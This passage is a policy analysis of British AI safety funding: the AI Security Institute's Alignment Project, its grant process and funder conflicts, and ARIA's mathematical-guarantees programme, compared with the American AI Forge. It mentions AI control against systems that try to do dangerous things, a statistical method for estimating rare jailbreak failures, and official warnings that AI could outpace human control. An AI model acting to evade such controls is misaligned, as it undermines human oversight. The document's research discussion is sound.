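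Regulation could give government examiners and companies a reason to use the agency's research. If Congress adopted something like the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, examiners would need reliable ways to test models, and companies would need methods that satisfied the examiners. Until then, a civilian research budget at CAISI or NSF, with a few programme managers who can stop failing projects, would be faster and cheaper to set up than a separate agency. It could also become the core of one later, much as older research offices did for IARPA.

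## The United Kingdom: a testing institute that also funds research, beside an ARPA-style agency

Some American proposals, such as CAISI+, would let the body that tests AI models also pay outsiders to do research. Britain's AI Security Institute already gives such grants, as well as testing models and doing its own research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), an ARPA-style agency, runs a separate programme on mathematical guarantees. Both are civilian bodies.

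### A tester with a grants budget

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, and it is part of the government's science department. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports a technical staff of over 100, including people who held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a recent evaluation, the institute measured the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese models that CAISI has also tested. The two models did about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

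The institute has much more money than its American counterpart. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reported that the government allocated the institute £120 million (about $160 million) in October for testing, research and technical standards. Even spread over three years, the annual amount would be roughly twice the $27 million the White House requested for CAISI for 2027.

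The institute's first grant scheme gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how hospitals, financial markets and other systems that society depends on could withstand AI failures. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the institute opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, and universities and nonprofits abroad could also apply. The Alignment Project, which followed in July 2025, is much larger.

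### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, in the AI Action Plan. By February 2026 the project's funding had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the fund's two goals: to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and to design systems that don't try. The first goal, which is AI control in its narrower sense, is half of the British agenda but one of many concerns in AI Forge.

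The institute sorted its research questions by academic discipline, from the most theoretical to the most experimental, while DARPA sorted AI Forge's challenges by operators' problems. The British approach makes it easier for an economist or a mathematician who has never worked on AI safety to find a suitable question, but it gives less guidance on who would use the answer.

The fund's backers include Canadian and Australian government bodies, ARIA, the national research funder UKRI, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, venture capital investors, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million. If the 60 projects announced in February share all £27 million, the average is £450,000, or about $600,000, well under AI Forge's limit of $1.5 million. Researchers can also ask for computing resources, and DIGIT reported at the launch that up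 to £5 million in cloud credits would be available.

Researchers of any nationality, in any country, could apply if they passed checks on their finances and legal status. Universities, nonprofits and companies were all eligible, and an organisation could submit any number of different proposals. Instead of a grant, companies may receive venture capital in return for a share of the business. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), people with no employer could also apply, and the institute would usually find an organisation to manage the money.

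Applicants began with a form that allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. Researchers at the institute, known as research sponsors, judged whether each idea was relevant, feasible, original and useful, and whether the team could do the work. A sponsor then spent about three or four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its proposal. To prevent sponsors from favouring teams they had helped, a separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions.

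The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. Most of the unsuccessful applicants had needed to write no more than 1,200 words.

A research sponsor has some of the duties of a DARPA programme manager. Sponsors help to shape a project before it starts and then typically call the team once a month. The institute pays monthly for work done, after the team reports on its milestones, and the funders can end a project that can't be completed. But the researchers choose their own question, and the rules don't require sponsors to make 60 projects fit together or to move money from weak projects to strong ones. The Alignment Project is therefore closer to the NSF than to DARPA, though it supervises projects more closely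 than the NSF usually does.

Payment in arrears is harmless for a large university but awkward for a small nonprofit, which has to pay the first month's salaries from its own funds. The institute may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

### One project: measuring failures too rare to see

Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is studying how to estimate the chance of failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, gives jailbreaks and subtle safety violations as examples. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is paying for four of the Alignment Project's studies, including this one. Each gets 165,000 Canadian dollars for a year, enough for roughly one researcher, with a possible second year.

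Suppose one model gives out dangerous instructions once in a million requests, and another does so once in 100,000. An evaluator who tries each model 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures from either, and would then wrongly conclude that they are equally safe. If each model handled ten million requests a day, the first would fail about ten times a day and the second about 100 times.

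Jiang plans to use statistical tools designed for rare events, which people who evaluate language models seldom use. Engineers use one of these tools, *splitting*, to estimate the chance of very rare accidents. It breaks a rare event into stages that are each much more common.

For example, the safer model might give out the instructions only if it first accepts a false excuse, then starts to answer, and then fails to stop itself. Suppose each stage happens one time in 100, given the one before. The evaluator runs 3,000 conversations and finds about 30 in which the model accepts the excuse. She saves those 30 and restarts each one 100 times from that point. The continuations differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. About 30 of these 3,000 new runs reach the second stage, and she repeats the process for the third. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated failure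 rate of one in a million, after 9,000 runs in total. Ordinary testing would need about ten million runs to see ten failures.

The method requires somebody to guess the stages, and it won't count a failure that happens in some other way. The result also depends on the mix of requests in the test, so, like AIQ's predictions, it gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for the right wording. But for mistakes that nobody is trying to cause, a regulator could use such a method to set a maximum failure rate and check whether a model meets it.

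In another project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, including what happens when a system's designers deliberately make it forget things.

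LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Of the institute's published examples, this is the closest to interpretability, but as with XAI's explanations, readable text may not reflect everything that influenced the answer.

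### ARIA and mathematical guarantees

ARIA resembles DARPA much more closely than the institute does. Under the 2022 law that created it, ministers fund it and appoint its chair, but they can direct it only on national security grounds. The institute has no such protection because it is part of a government department.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's total. Its researchers are developing mathematical languages for describing a system and what it must never do. To make software for an electricity grid, for instance, engineers could write a model of the grid and set a limit on the risk of a blackout. An AI system would then propose a controller and a proof that it keeps the risk within the limit. A simple program could check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it, but the guarantee would hold only as far as the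 model matches the real grid.

According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical systems. It would therefore use AI to do safety work as well as trying to make AI itself safe.

ARIA and the institute are connected mainly through the Alignment Project, which ARIA helps to fund. Neither manages the other, but their interests overlap. For example, ARIA has paid for work on the learning theory of AI safety that would also have suited the institute's agenda.

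### Britain and the United States compared

The table sets the Alignment Project beside AI Forge, the closest American equivalent.

| | Britain: Alignment Project | United States: AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Civilian, with foreign governments, companies and philanthropies | Mostly defence and intelligence; NSF and CAISI are civilian |
| Who may apply | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country | US universities and military academies |
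| Length of awards | Usually 6 to 24 months; 4 to 6 if the institute pays directly | Up to 12 months |
| Openness of results | Researchers own their results; limits on publication vary by funder and project | Permissive open-source licence expected |
| Does the tester also fund? | Yes | No; CAISI is a sponsor, but DARPA and NSF fund the research |

Surprisingly, the defence-led programme has the stricter rule on openness. The British fund gets a free worldwide licence to use whatever its researchers produce, but the licence doesn't oblige anyone to publish it. The institute expects more restrictions on projects that take venture capital, where investors may want to keep a useful method to themselves. Most academics will publish anyway, so the rule matters most for companies, which can't lead AI Forge projects.

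The British-led Alignment Project is open to applicants whom AI Forge excludes. The nonprofit Redwood Research, for example, could have applied, and its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, advises the fund. The Stanford physicists have a grant from it, although Stanford isn't among the universities listed as taking part in AI Forge. Funding researchers abroad is sensible for a small country, because a method for catching a misbehaving model works equally well wherever it was invented.

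The institute's research sponsors work alongside the people who test models, which should help it choose useful projects. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the Alignment Project's own team reviews each final report to decide whether the researchers delivered what they promised. This review is much less demanding than NIST's hidden-model tests for TrojAI. The institute has the staff to run similar tests on methods that are ready for them.

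Britain also started sooner. The institute announced its grants less than seven months after the launch, though about three months later than planned. In early December 2026, AI Forge had been open for just over six months, so it had not yet taken longer than the institute to go from launch to grants. The American delay was in the ten months between the Action Plan and AI Forge's launch.

Nobody can yet say which country's arrangement produces better research, because a two-year project that began in early 2026 will end in 2028 and AI Forge has announced no projects. The results will also be hard to interpret because the two programmes differ in many ways. If the British projects turn out better, the reason could be the institute's experience of testing, the longer awards or the wider choice of applicants.

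### Company money

The institute tests models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies support its research fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, enough for 12 average grants. Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, is one of the fund's expert advisers. If the institute wants another donation, it may be reluctant to publish a test result that embarrasses a donor, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

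Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reported OpenAI's assurance that its money would only increase the number of projects funded and would not influence which were chosen. The separate assessment panel makes this more credible, but the rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so the assurance also depends on OpenAI's restraint. The institute could settle this by publishing which funder paid for each project and whether that funder had a say in choosing it.

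Bengio may also have a conflict of interest, because he advises the fund and the nonprofit he founded received a grant from it. The institute says it considers such conflicts from the first review, and the advisers' stated role is to guide the fund's direction, not to choose who gets grants. The field is so small that excluding every adviser's organisation would rule out some of the best applicants.

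Outside the fund, companies are also becoming more important to British research on AI risks. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in computing, access to models and technical support to a new government biosecurity laboratory, to which the government is contributing £100 million.

### Small sums and an uncertain second round

At the fund's launch, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", but the £27 million fund is modest by that standard. It is less than a quarter of what the government allocated to the institute in October 2026, and some of the fund's money came from other countries and companies.

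On the other hand, OpenAI described the project as one of the largest dedicated funding efforts for independent alignment research so far. That is a fair defence of the fund, though it is discouraging that the field gets so little funding. Small grants also suit much of this work. A mathematician mainly needs time and perhaps a postdoc, and Jiang's project could produce a useful method for very little money. Experiments on large models cost more, so the computing credits are important.

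The lack of continuity is probably a bigger problem than the size of the grants, because a researcher drawn into the field by the first call can't build a career on one grant. In February the institute said applications for a second round would open in the summer. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It had encouraged the more than 700 teams that missed out in the first round to revise their ideas and try again.

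### The turn towards security

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the science minister, told MPs that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the national security community and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

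The AI Now Institute (2025), a research organisation critical of the AI industry, saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the military use of frontier AI. It argued that such systems could threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

The best reply is the institute's later work, which shows that it is concerned with more than criminals and hostile states. Five months after the change of name, it launched the Alignment Project, which doesn't require research to serve a defence customer. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the risk of losing control of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy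 Burnham*, the directors warn that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they call this highly uncertain. They also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter doesn't address AI Now's worry about military use, which the defence partnership may still encourage.

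MPs have a different complaint, which is that the institute lacks power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists gaps in British law, including the lack of any legal right of access to AI models and of independent checks on companies' safety claims. Burnham's principles for a global agreement, announced 12 days later, include such checks, possibly by experts working inside the companies.

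A legal right to test companies' models would also reduce the conflict of interest in the Alignment Project. The institute relies on the same few companies for models to test and for part of its grant money. With that right, a company that disliked the institute's findings could still withhold a donation, but it could not prevent further tests by refusing access to its models.
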